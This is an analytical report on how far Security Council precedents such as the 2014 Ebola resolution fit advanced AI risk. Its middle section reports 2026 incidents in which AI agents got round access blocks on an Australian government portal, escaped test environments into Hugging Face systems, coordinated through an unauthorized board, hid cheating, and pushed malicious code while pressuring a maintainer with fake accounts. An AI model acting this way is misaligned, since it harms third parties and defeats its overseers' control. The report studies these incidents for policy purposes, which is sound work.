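# How far health, climate and cyber precedents fit advanced AI risk at the UN Security Council

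## What the Security Council can act on, and five tests for a precedent

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security, and its decisions on these matters can bind every member state. Its founders in 1945 were thinking mainly of wars between states. The Council has since taken up civil wars, terrorism and, less often, non-military dangers. It treated an epidemic as a threat to the peace in 2014, failed to agree on climate change in 2021, and has discussed cyberattacks for a decade without adopting a text of its own on them.

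Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate for Council action. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that AI was changing security faster than institutions could adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. How far the health, climate and cyber precedents apply to AI depends on what the Council may legally do, how it votes, and in what ways AI resembles an epidemic, a warming climate or a hacked power grid.

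### Members, votes and vetoes

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, each member has one vote, and procedural decisions need nine votes in favour. All other decisions, called substantive, need nine votes in favour and the concurrence of the permanent members, so any one of the five can veto a text by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, the text then passes if it has nine votes in favour.

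The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. The United Kingdom and France have cast none since 1990. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a New York research group that follows the Council, traces the veto to the great powers' refusal to join a body that could commit them to enforcement they had not agreed to. It also blames careless use of the veto for failures in several major crises.

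Article 27(3) of the Charter also narrowly limits self-interested voting. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement. Members have hardly ever observed the rule since 1960, and it does not cover coercive decisions under Chapter VII. A permanent member could therefore lawfully veto binding measures aimed at its own AI companies.

No permanent member can block a Security Council discussion of AI by itself, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) recounts that members have come to accept that adding an agenda item, convening a meeting and inviting a speaker are all procedural. Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on* records that on 31 January 2022, less than a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, ten members voted to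 go ahead with a meeting that Russia and China opposed. A procedural vote still needs nine members in favour to pass. In March 2018 a proposed meeting on Syria got eight votes and did not take place.

If members disagree about whether a proposal is procedural, they vote on that question separately, and by long practice the veto applies to that vote. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Is the process for recommending an SG a “procedural” or a “substantive” question?*, find no case of this "double veto" since 1948. They consider its present validity uncertain, because in 1959 a Council president held to a ruling over Soviet objections. Many of the early disputes concerned the creation of subsidiary bodies, so the double veto could return if members proposed a standing committee on AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* holds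 that a dedicated body or a new agenda item would need a consensus that the permanent members do not have. For the agenda item, this is a judgement about politics, since the rule requires only nine votes.

### What the Charter allows

Under Article 24, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether it is likely to endanger the peace. This article is in Chapter VI, under which the Council mostly makes recommendations.

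Before the Security Council can impose coercive measures, it must determine under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then act under Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, such as interrupting trade, transport and communications, or under Article 42, which covers the use of force. Some lawyers read the phrase "other means of communication" in Article 41 as support for measures against digital networks. An embargo on computer chips would not depend on that reading, because Article 41 already covers economic relations.

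None of these provisions names a technology. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) calls the Charter technology-neutral because its rules depend on effects and consequences. The International Court of Justice similarly held in 1996 that the rules on force apply whatever the weapon. The Charter's age is therefore no obstacle to action on AI, but this does not establish that AI as such belongs before the Council. Russia has questioned how such a broad theme relates to the Council's mandate, and proponents have to answer by connecting a particular use or failure of AI to international peace.

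Whether the connection is good enough is a political question. Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace, set a standard of proof or list eligible causes, and Security Council Report describes findings under it as "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal". The Council can find a threat in something that has not yet killed anyone if nine members agree and no permanent member vetoes, and it can decline to find one in a catastrophe.

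For the same reason, a past Council decision can persuade members but does not bind them. States must carry out the Council's decisions, but the Charter does not require the Council to decide similar cases the same way, as a court may have to. The Council determined that the 2014 Ebola outbreak was a threat to the peace. In 2020 it described COVID-19, which had killed many times more people, only as "likely to endanger" the peace, the milder wording of Chapter VI. Earlier texts still matter in negotiations because delegations find it awkward to reject wording their governments have accepted. Security Council Report wants the UN Secretariat to keep a file of such agreed language on technology.

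Securitization is the process by which an issue, such as an epidemic or a computer program, comes to be accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The Copenhagen School of security studies, in particular Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed the idea in the 1990s. On their account, someone with standing declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and the declaration succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. A slight danger may therefore become a security issue while a grave one never does.

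In the Council, the audience is fifteen governments, and their acceptance shows in the wording of the texts they adopt. Wæver himself was wary of treating an issue as an emergency, because doing so takes it out of ordinary politics and gives it to a few people. With AI, those few would be fifteen states, five of them with vetoes. The General Assembly, by contrast, has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country has a voice. The argument for using the Council is that Article 25 makes its decisions binding on member states, whereas the Assembly can recommend an embargo but not impose one.

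### From informal meeting to binding resolution

Much of what the Council and its members produce falls well short of a decision that anyone must obey. The usual forms, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Form | How it comes about | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | One or more members call it, informally | Usually no record and no outcome |
| Formal meeting, such as an open debate | Members adopt the agenda, by nine votes if anyone objects | A public record of national positions |
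| Press statement | All fifteen members agree; the president reads it to the press | A common position addressed to the media |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members agree; the president reads it out in a public meeting | A formal Council document, weaker than a resolution |
| Resolution outside Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto | Mostly requests and recommendations, depending on the wording |
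| Chapter VII resolution | Nine votes, no veto and a finding under Article 39 | Can impose binding measures on all UN members |

Arria-formula meetings, which Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) describes, are so informal that, as The Procedure of the UN Security Council points out, a Secretariat note says they are not "an activity of the Council". Nearly two-thirds of the 23 meetings the Council has devoted to technology since late 2016 took this form. Some members also issue texts without the others. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece published a joint statement on AI, which commits those four governments but is not an output of the Council. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, welcomed the statement for leaving open the possibility of later work.

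The order in the table is a guide to political weight. Sievers and Daws (2016) explain in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* that a decision's format creates no legal hierarchy and that its legal force depends on its content. Politically weaker texts are not always easier to adopt, because any of the fifteen members, including the elected ones, can block a presidential statement, whereas a resolution can pass despite several abstentions. In 2025 the Council adopted 44 resolutions and only eight presidential statements, along with 35 press statements, according to figures its president gave the United Nations General Assembly.

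### Three kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" covers dangers with different causes, and a precedent may fit one but not another. Military use is the deliberate use of AI by armed forces or armed groups, for instance to select targets. Guterres spoke at length about it in November 2026, and called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command a recipe for catastrophe. Misuse by people means that a criminal, a terrorist or a government agency uses a generally available system to cause harm, such as by launching a cyberattack, running a disinformation campaign or making a biological weapon.

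Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is a particular concern with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using software, the internet or other tools. It may happen without any hostile person being involved. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, listed loss of human control separately from malicious use when he briefed the Council in September 2025, according to the United Nations meeting summary. A year later he told the Council that no state could contain the danger alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

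The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divides the risks differently. It separates military uses of AI from the risks that civilian AI poses to peace, which puts misuse and loss of control together. These two are better kept apart when judging precedents, because different precedents fit them. A rule against terrorists acquiring weapons applies only where someone intends harm, so it is a fair model for misuse but a poor one for a system that nobody is directing. An epidemic spreads without anyone intending it and is in that respect closer to loss of control, but it has little bearing on targeting software that a defence ministry chose to buy. The NYU Center on International Cooperation observes that the Council's designers had identifiable actors and attributable conduct in mind. Military use comes closest to this. The categories overlap, since an army could lose control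 of its own AI agent.

### The five tests

Five questions help to judge how closely a precedent resembles advanced AI risk. A close resemblance to a case in which the Council failed is a reason not to expect success.

Passing the test of *present harm* depends on whether there are already identifiable victims, how many there are, and whether anyone can trace their injuries to the source in dispute. AI-assisted targeting in current wars can pass more easily than loss of control, where the evidence so far is largely incidents and experiments without casualties.

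The test of future risk is *How uncertain is the future harm?* It covers the harm's likelihood, size and timing, and whether experts disagree about all three or only about the timing. The Charter allows for foresight, since a threat is by definition something that has not yet fully happened. Security Council Report argues for anticipation because a technology's dangers may become visible only after people have deployed it at scale, when it is harder to contain. But if the Council could base a finding on forecasts, it could restrict a useful technology on evidence that later turns out to be wrong.

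The private control test concerns who controls the source, which may be a government, an armed group, a company or nobody. This matters because Article 25 binds states, and a Council decision normally reaches a company through the laws of the country where it operates. Guterres has asked that accountability extend to the companies that build AI. A useful precedent for this test would be a case where the Council changed how private firms behave by acting through their governments.

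The location test is whether a threat can be tied to a place. An outbreak or a mine is in a particular place, and the Council can send a mission there or name the state responsible. An AI system may run in data centres in several countries, act on computers in others, and exist in copies that anyone can download. Investigators of cyberattacks already face this problem, because the evidence is scattered across jurisdictions and finding the machine may not reveal who gave the order. Still, data centres have physical addresses, so AI is easier to locate than it can sound.

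The last question, *Whose agreement is needed?*, is the test of consent. It covers the votes of the permanent members and host-state consent, which is the agreement of the government on whose territory a UN mission or measure operates. Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement under Chapter VII, so the Council can legally override an unwilling host. But a host with a veto can block that enforcement, and most of the companies that build frontier AI are headquartered in the United States or China, which both have vetoes.

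## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents built by leading American companies entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. In one case the victim was a national government. According to the companies, no one intended this, and most of the agents were being tested or trained at the time. These incidents are the main evidence so far that something like loss of control can happen outside a laboratory.

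### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a public website where researchers could look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. On 18 June 2026, a research team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that the agent met repeated blocks, looked for other ways to get the information, and ended up in parts of the website that were closed to the public (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

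Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It also notes that this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up lasting access. Albanese likewise said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network, though a forensic investigation was still under way. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian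 healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes a stronger claim by Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, that the system had not "in any way" been compromised. That claim is too strong if, as OpenAI reported, the agent wrote a file to the server.

OpenAI was slow to report the breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, in a review of billions of past agent runs, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the message to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw it the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Information Age, the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the government was still not confident that it knew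 what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

Albanese made the breach public on the evening of 23 September, New York time, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern", and that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in a way that was also unacceptable. More generally, he said that "humans must remain in control". He announced a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to a parliamentary committee on AI, and promised urgent advice on whether to involve the federal police.

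OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Eight days later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but now thought it better to notify them early, even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

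On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and they also include options for a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". The government did not publish the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

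### Hugging Face and the other disclosed cases

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, lasted much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the closed environments in which the company was evaluating them and entered Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the platform's own forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. That is an average of one action every 25 seconds. The UN's scientific panel on AI described in a September brief how several agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board.

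OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real third-party systems during tests. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none.

The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, disclosed in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test in July. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained the project. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute says no harm resulted.

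These are only the named cases. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company was still searching for further cases, and OpenAI has said it spends more than US$500,000 a day on the search. None of the incidents described here is known to have caused death or injury.

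### A warning or a contained failure

On the day the Australian breach became public, Marles called it a warning about a technology "being developed without safeguards and without guardrails in place". He also assured Australians that the impact was "relatively minor", that the data were not particularly sensitive, and that the government had since published them. People have argued over these two readings of the breach ever since.

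Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, had given the Security Council the alarmed view earlier that day. He said of the summer's incidents in general that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating, and that a human who did the same would have committed crimes. He called the dangers "real and imminent". He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating such dangers as marketing, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. Anthropic's envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the Australian committee that some of the risks "are no longer theoretical". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but it was also admitting failures by its own models.

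The less alarming reading is that these were accidents in testing with familiar remedies. Developers can isolate their tests better, and website owners can fix the security holes. Kwon described the Australian breach as "not super-sophisticated", and Marles compared the portal to a yard without a particularly high fence. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall (2026) quotes Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University, who urged governments and their IT staff to strengthen security. He also thought that OpenAI should bear the responsibility, whatever the intent.

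The damage was better contained than the agents were. The agent in the Australian case broke in while doing an ordinary office task. OpenAI had sent it onto the open internet to do research, so it did not have to escape from a sealed test. In the British case, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attack did not fall. This weakens the idea that such models act recklessly only because they think they are in a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so this improvement may not carry over to real use.

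Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on which part of the definition one emphasizes. People could not reliably direct the agents, but nothing in the published accounts of the Australian breach suggests that OpenAI tried to stop its agent and failed. The company did not notice the agent's actions until weeks later, which is a failure of supervision. That is less frightening than an agent resisting shutdown, but an unsupervised agent can still do a lot of harm before anyone tries to stop it. The reassuring facts in the Australian case also depend heavily on OpenAI's review of its own records.

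### The Australian breach under the five tests

The victim is identifiable, and OpenAI itself connected the intrusion to its model, but the known harm is small. It consists of a portal that the government had to close, data that it moved to more secure systems, and the working time of several agencies. Albanese said there was no evidence that any individual was affected. A delegation asking the Security Council to act on present harm alone would have very little to point to.

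The argument for action would therefore have to rest on future risk. OpenAI searched billions of runs and has notified a little over 100 organizations, so intrusions appear to be rare relative to the number of runs. However, developers run so many agents that a rare fault can still affect many victims. The Australian agent got into a poorly protected statistics website. Nobody can tell from this one case how often an agent will get into a more important system, such as a hospital network, or how much damage it would do there, so experts who agree on every fact of the breach can still disagree about the future risk.

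OpenAI, a private company, built the model, set the task, kept the only full record of what happened and decided when to tell the government. Australia's signals intelligence agency could examine the server but needed the company's help to examine the model or OpenAI's logs. Any Council decision would have had to be applied to OpenAI through American law. The company was willing to cooperate in this case. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

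The location test gives an unusually clear result for a cyber incident. The affected server belonged to an Australian agency, and the developer, OpenAI, is an American company. But the result is clear because OpenAI admitted the intrusion. If it had kept silent, or if the agent had belonged to a developer with more to hide, Australia might have found an intrusion it could not explain or, more probably, might never have known about it.

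Australia could easily have consented to an international inquiry on its own servers. But OpenAI held the evidence such an inquiry would most need, so the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council, would also have been involved. Relations between the two governments were good. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania told Hall that Australia wants OpenAI in the country, "so they should be able to figure it out".

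No state intended these incidents, and the Council is not used to dealing with such cases. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and Albanese assumed that the research behind the breach had a commercial purpose. International law does not automatically hold a state responsible for what a private company does. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have had to show either that the American government directed OpenAI or that it failed in a duty to prevent harm from its territory. There is no evidence that it directed OpenAI, and states disagree about how far such a duty binds them in cyberspace. The British test differs because a government body was operating the model, though it did not intend an attack.

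The absence of intent would not rule out a finding under Article 39, but it makes it harder in practice for the Council to respond. The Council usually responds to a threat by telling someone to stop, and then pressuring them if they do not. In the Australian case there was no hostile government or armed group to address, and the company had already apologized.

### If Australia had written to the Council

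Australia does not appear to have taken the breach to the Security Council. The steps Albanese announced were a call to the company and domestic inquiries. The Council met on frontier AI on 23 September, with Altman among the speakers, but Albanese disclosed the breach only that evening, according to Hall and Xinhua. Delegations that spoke before then had no public account to cite. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions the disclosure as background to the meeting. A delegation may have referred to the breach in a later debate, but no state seems to have made a formal request about it.

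Australia could nevertheless have easily sent the Council a letter. Article 35 of the Charter allows any UN member to bring to the Council's attention a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction or give rise to a dispute. Australia had no seat on the Council in 2026 and would not have needed one. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against armed attacks and requires states to report its use to the Council, but an agent that reads files and leaves a small one behind falls far short of an armed attack. Under Article 39, the Council itself determines whether there is a threat to the peace, so Australia could only have urged members to find one.

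The letter would then have had to say what kind of matter this was.

An international *dispute* is a disagreement between states about law, fact or interests, in which one side makes a claim and the other rejects it. Because OpenAI is not a state, Australia could have turned its complaint about OpenAI into a dispute only by accusing the United States, most plausibly of failing to restrain a company under its jurisdiction, and only if the United States denied the accusation. This would have had one tactical advantage for Australia, because under Article 27(3) the United States, as a party, would in principle have lost its veto over a recommendation. But members hardly ever observe that rule, and Australia would have had to accuse its closest military ally to invoke it. Under Article 33, the parties to a dispute are also expected to try negotiation first, and Australia was already getting answers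 from OpenAI by asking for them.

The breach is best described as a *situation*, which requires no accused party. Even so, the breach on its own caused little friction between the two governments. Australia would have had a better argument if its letter had covered the whole series of incidents, which involved more than one developer and over 100 notified organizations around the world. It could then have asked the Council to consider what would have happened if the same agent had entered a ministry in a country on bad terms with the United States. Officials there would have found an intrusion from an American company's systems, with no explanation for twelve weeks, and might reasonably have taken it for espionage or the start of an attack. The Council exists partly to prevent such misunderstandings. This example would also have focused the letter on the delay rather than the stolen statistics.

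Calling the breach a *threat to the peace* was legally possible, but the facts would barely have supported it. Any opponent could have quoted Australia's own acting prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor". A more careful letter would have used the language of Chapter VI and described further incidents as likely to endanger peace and security if governments kept learning of them late. That would have left the stronger finding for a worse case.

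Australia would have addressed the letter to the Council's president, and it could have had the text circulated as a Council document without a vote. It could then have asked for a meeting. The Council's provisional rules require the president to call one when a state brings a matter under Article 35, but in practice the president consults the members first, and a request from outside the Council is more likely to succeed if a member supports it. France would have been an obvious choice, since it held the presidency in September and had convened the meeting on frontier AI. If a member had objected, the Council could have approved the meeting with nine votes. Australia could also have asked to take part in the discussion, without a vote, as a state whose interests the matter specially affected.

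Beyond a meeting, Australia could usefully have requested faster notice, since the breach did little damage but the notice came late. The Council could have issued a presidential statement encouraging governments to make sure AI developers promptly tell the authorities of any country whose systems their agents enter. It could also have asked the Secretary-General to report on such incidents. It could have ordered an investigation under Article 34, but investigators would have depended on OpenAI's records, and Australia had already begun its own forensic inquiry.

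The Security Council could have recommended under Chapter VI, or required under Chapter VII, that all states adopt reporting rules with a deadline counted from the day a developer discovers an intrusion. A binding resolution would have been awkward for Australia, which had no such rule in September and whose government agreed in November only to consider one. A recommendation would have been easier to defend and would have matched what OpenAI and Anthropic said they would accept.

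The investigation and both resolutions would have gone to a substantive vote, in which OpenAI's home state has a veto.

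## Ebola in 2014 and the test of present harm

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were already suffering severe harm when they asked the United Nations for help against Ebola in August 2014, whereas Australia would have had almost no injury to report in a letter about the Medicare portal. The virus had been spreading since late 2013, and treatment centres had too few beds for the people dying of it. On 18 September the Security Council adopted resolution 2177, which called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. Burci and Quirin (2014) note in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* that the Council had never before said this of a disease outbreak as such. The resolution is the strongest precedent for treating a danger as a security threat when no government or armed group created it.

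### The vote of 18 September 2014

Margaret Chan, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), told the Council that more than 5,500 people had reportedly caught the virus and that far more than 2,500 had died, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). She called these figures vast underestimates. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on Ebola, said cases were doubling every three weeks and the response had to become twenty times larger. Jackson Niamah of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, speaking by video from the Liberian capital, Monrovia, said his team was turning away patients, who were dying at the front door.

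The presidents of the three countries had written to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on 29 August, asking for a coordinated international effort to end the outbreak and support for economies hurt by trade and transport restrictions. Their foreign ministers then spoke at the Council meeting. The United States proposed the resolution, and all fifteen members voted for it. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored it, more than any previous resolution. The Global Observatory, published by the International Peace Institute, gives the number as 134.

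Council members determined in the preamble that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" made it "a threat to international peace and security". Their reason, given just before, was that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and, unless contained, might lead to more civil unrest and a worse political and security climate. The Council was therefore concerned about the deaths partly because they might destabilize three weak states.

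The Council called on other governments to lift general travel and border restrictions, and to send field hospitals, laboratories, trained staff and aircraft. It urged them to follow the recommendations WHO had issued after declaring an international health emergency in August. It also called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. None of this was compulsory, and Burci and Quirin reported two months later that states were unevenly following WHO's advice against closing borders. Ban set up an emergency health mission under his own authority, and the General Assembly backed it the next day. The Council mainly gave the crisis political weight, which may have helped raise money and keep flights running.

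### Why no member opposed it

Before the vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey argued in *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014) that Ebola endangered food, housing, travel and trade, as well as health, across a whole region. They pointed out that the virus had already crossed several borders, and that Liberia and Sierra Leone were especially vulnerable to unrest because they were post-conflict states.

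Sierra Leone's civil war had ended in 2002 and Liberia's in 2003. The UN still had a peacekeeping mission in Liberia, and the Council had postponed a planned reduction of it three days before the Ebola vote. Members could therefore see the disease as their business without a new theory of security, because it could undo a peace they had supported for more than a decade. Liberia's foreign minister told them that his government had already been struggling to find work for young people, some of them former fighters. Wilson's *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak* finds the same concern throughout the debates. Even Russia, which has been wary of broad themes such as AI, suggested at a later meeting that the epidemic might reignite dormant conflicts.

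The outbreak was also almost entirely confined to three neighbouring countries, so other governments knew where to send laboratories and gloves. The three countries' governments wanted help, so nobody had to argue about sovereignty. States further away had reason to pay for the help, because travellers could carry the virus to them.

Just as important, the resolution accused no permanent member and required none of them to give anything they had not chosen to give. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries", and nobody at the meeting blamed anyone else for it. The United States had already announced it would send 3,000 troops. The United Kingdom was paying for hundreds of hospital beds in Sierra Leone, France was concentrating on Guinea, and China and Russia were sending specialists and supplies. All five used the meeting to describe what they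 were giving. The request to reopen borders affected West African governments most.

COVID-19 did far more harm than Ebola but got a weaker response. On the eve of the Council's vote on it, WHO had counted 10,185,374 cases and 503,862 deaths, according to the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call*. The death count was about two hundred times the number of Ebola deaths reported to members in 2014. Secretary-General António Guterres had appealed for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020, but the Council took more than three months to support him. Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) attributes the delay largely to a dispute between China and the United States. American diplomats first wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. After President Donald Trump halted funding for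 WHO in April, they refused to mention the organization, while China insisted on mentioning it. In May they rejected even a reference to the UN's "specialized health agencies", as CNN (2020) reported. Resolution 2532 passed unanimously on 1 July, with no mention of WHO and with the milder finding that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security. The Council did demand a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda, a stronger demand than any it made over Ebola, but the delay had greatly reduced its value.

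HIV/AIDS had killed many more people than either. According to Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council’s Mandate to Address*, the Council's 2011 resolution on HIV/AIDS cited 25 million deaths but did not call the epidemic a threat. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, members again avoided calling the disease itself a threat and recalled their existing finding about the country's conflict. A commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) therefore warns against seeing the securitization of health as a linear process. The scale of harm is not enough to produce a strong finding. Speed does not explain the difference either, because COVID-19 spread much faster than Ebola.

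### Did the Council stretch its mandate?

Colombia, which had no seat on the Council in 2014, supported aid to West Africa but objected to the finding. Its delegate said Ebola could erode stability in some affected countries, but this did not make it a threat to international peace and security in general. He wanted the General Assembly to decide which UN body was competent. Some legal scholars had made a similar objection in 2000, when the Council first debated HIV/AIDS. If illness counts as a security matter because it weakens states, a famine or a banking crisis might count too, and the Council's fifteen members could claim authority over almost any misfortune.

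Pobjie replies that "international peace and security" is a general term whose meaning changes with practice. The Council's president had said in 1992 that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could threaten peace. The International Court of Justice has held that each UN organ must determine its own jurisdiction, at least in the first place. The unanimous vote in 2014, with 130 sponsors, is good evidence that the wider membership accepted how the Council judged its own jurisdiction. Pobjie thinks the Charter's purposes and principles still limit the Council's discretion, but she finds it unclear whether a court could directly review a decision that exceeded those limits.

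Other critics feared a "militarization of health". In reply, Ilja Richard Pavone points out in *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016) that the Council authorized no force and only recommended measures. Burci and Quirin, who were both lawyers at WHO, also considered the response proportionate, with the Council handling the security consequences and WHO the medical work.

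These replies answer the charge that the Council seized too much power well, but they are less effective against Frau (2016). In *Law as an Antidote*, Frau leaves the Council off the list of bodies that international law equips to fight an outbreak, and complains that its resolution contained no effective legal remedy. Wilson explains why it could hardly have contained one. Sanctions work by pressuring whoever is responsible for a threat, and military force needs a target, but the Ebola outbreak had no responsible party and no military target.

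Lawyers also disagree about whether resolution 2177 contains an Article 39 finding. Pavone says that it does, and Burci and Quirin think that the wording points to Chapter VII. Pobjie says that it does not, because the Council wrote "threat to international peace and security" rather than Article 39's shorter phrase, "threat to the peace". The wording cannot settle the matter. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council also used the longer phrase about Somalia in 1992 and then took Chapter VII measures. The answer mattered little in 2014, because the Council imposed no measures. A delegation that wanted binding limits on AI models or computer chips could cite resolution 2177 to show that a non-military danger belongs before the Council, but not to show that the Council has ever used compulsory powers against one.

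### Which AI harms anyone could count

A laboratory test could show that a patient had Ebola, and WHO added up the cases that governments reported. The totals were too low, but nobody in the Council chamber suggested they were too high, and this undisputed minimum was enough for a vote. Few AI harms yet have even an undisputed minimum count.

Intrusions by AI agents come closest to the kind of countable harm Ebola caused. They leave traces on computers, so investigators can count the organizations affected, the hours a hospital went without its records and any patients who died as a result. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations in 2026 already provide a rough count, but of security incidents with no known deaths or injuries. That figure also comes from the company whose agents were responsible, while the Ebola figures came from health authorities, which had no comparable reason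 to understate the harm.

People die in wars where armed forces use AI, but AI's contribution to those deaths is hard to measure. Families, journalists and UN staff can often establish who died in an air strike, but seldom whether officers would have chosen the same target without the software. Armed forces hold most of the records that might show this. If the Council condemned such a strike, it would probably be responding to the war rather than to AI.

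The same problem would arise if terrorists used an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Health ministries could count the victims much as they did in 2014, and the Council could respond to the attack at once. But blaming the model would require showing what the attackers could have done without it. The harm from disinformation is even harder to attribute, because no test can show which rioters a fabricated video persuaded, even when police can count the people killed in the riot.

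Loss of control has caused no comparable casualties. The Ebola vote is still a useful precedent for a delegation worried about it, because Council members were also reacting to where the numbers were heading. Wilson reports 8,641 deaths by mid-January 2015, more than three times the figure Chan had given four months earlier. But Nabarro could show the Council a measured trend. OpenAI's total came from one company's search of old records, and it does not show whether such incidents are becoming more frequent or more harmful. If governments required developers to report incidents under common definitions, the Council would eventually have trend data for AI as well.

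Better evidence could also make agreement harder. Tracing Ebola to its source didn't put the blame on anyone, whereas the United States and China quarrelled over the origin of COVID-19, among other things. To prove that a frontier AI system caused an injury, investigators would normally have to identify the model, and therefore its developer, which would most likely be American or Chinese. The permanent members might then see a disaster with thousands of confirmed victims as much more like COVID-19 than Ebola.

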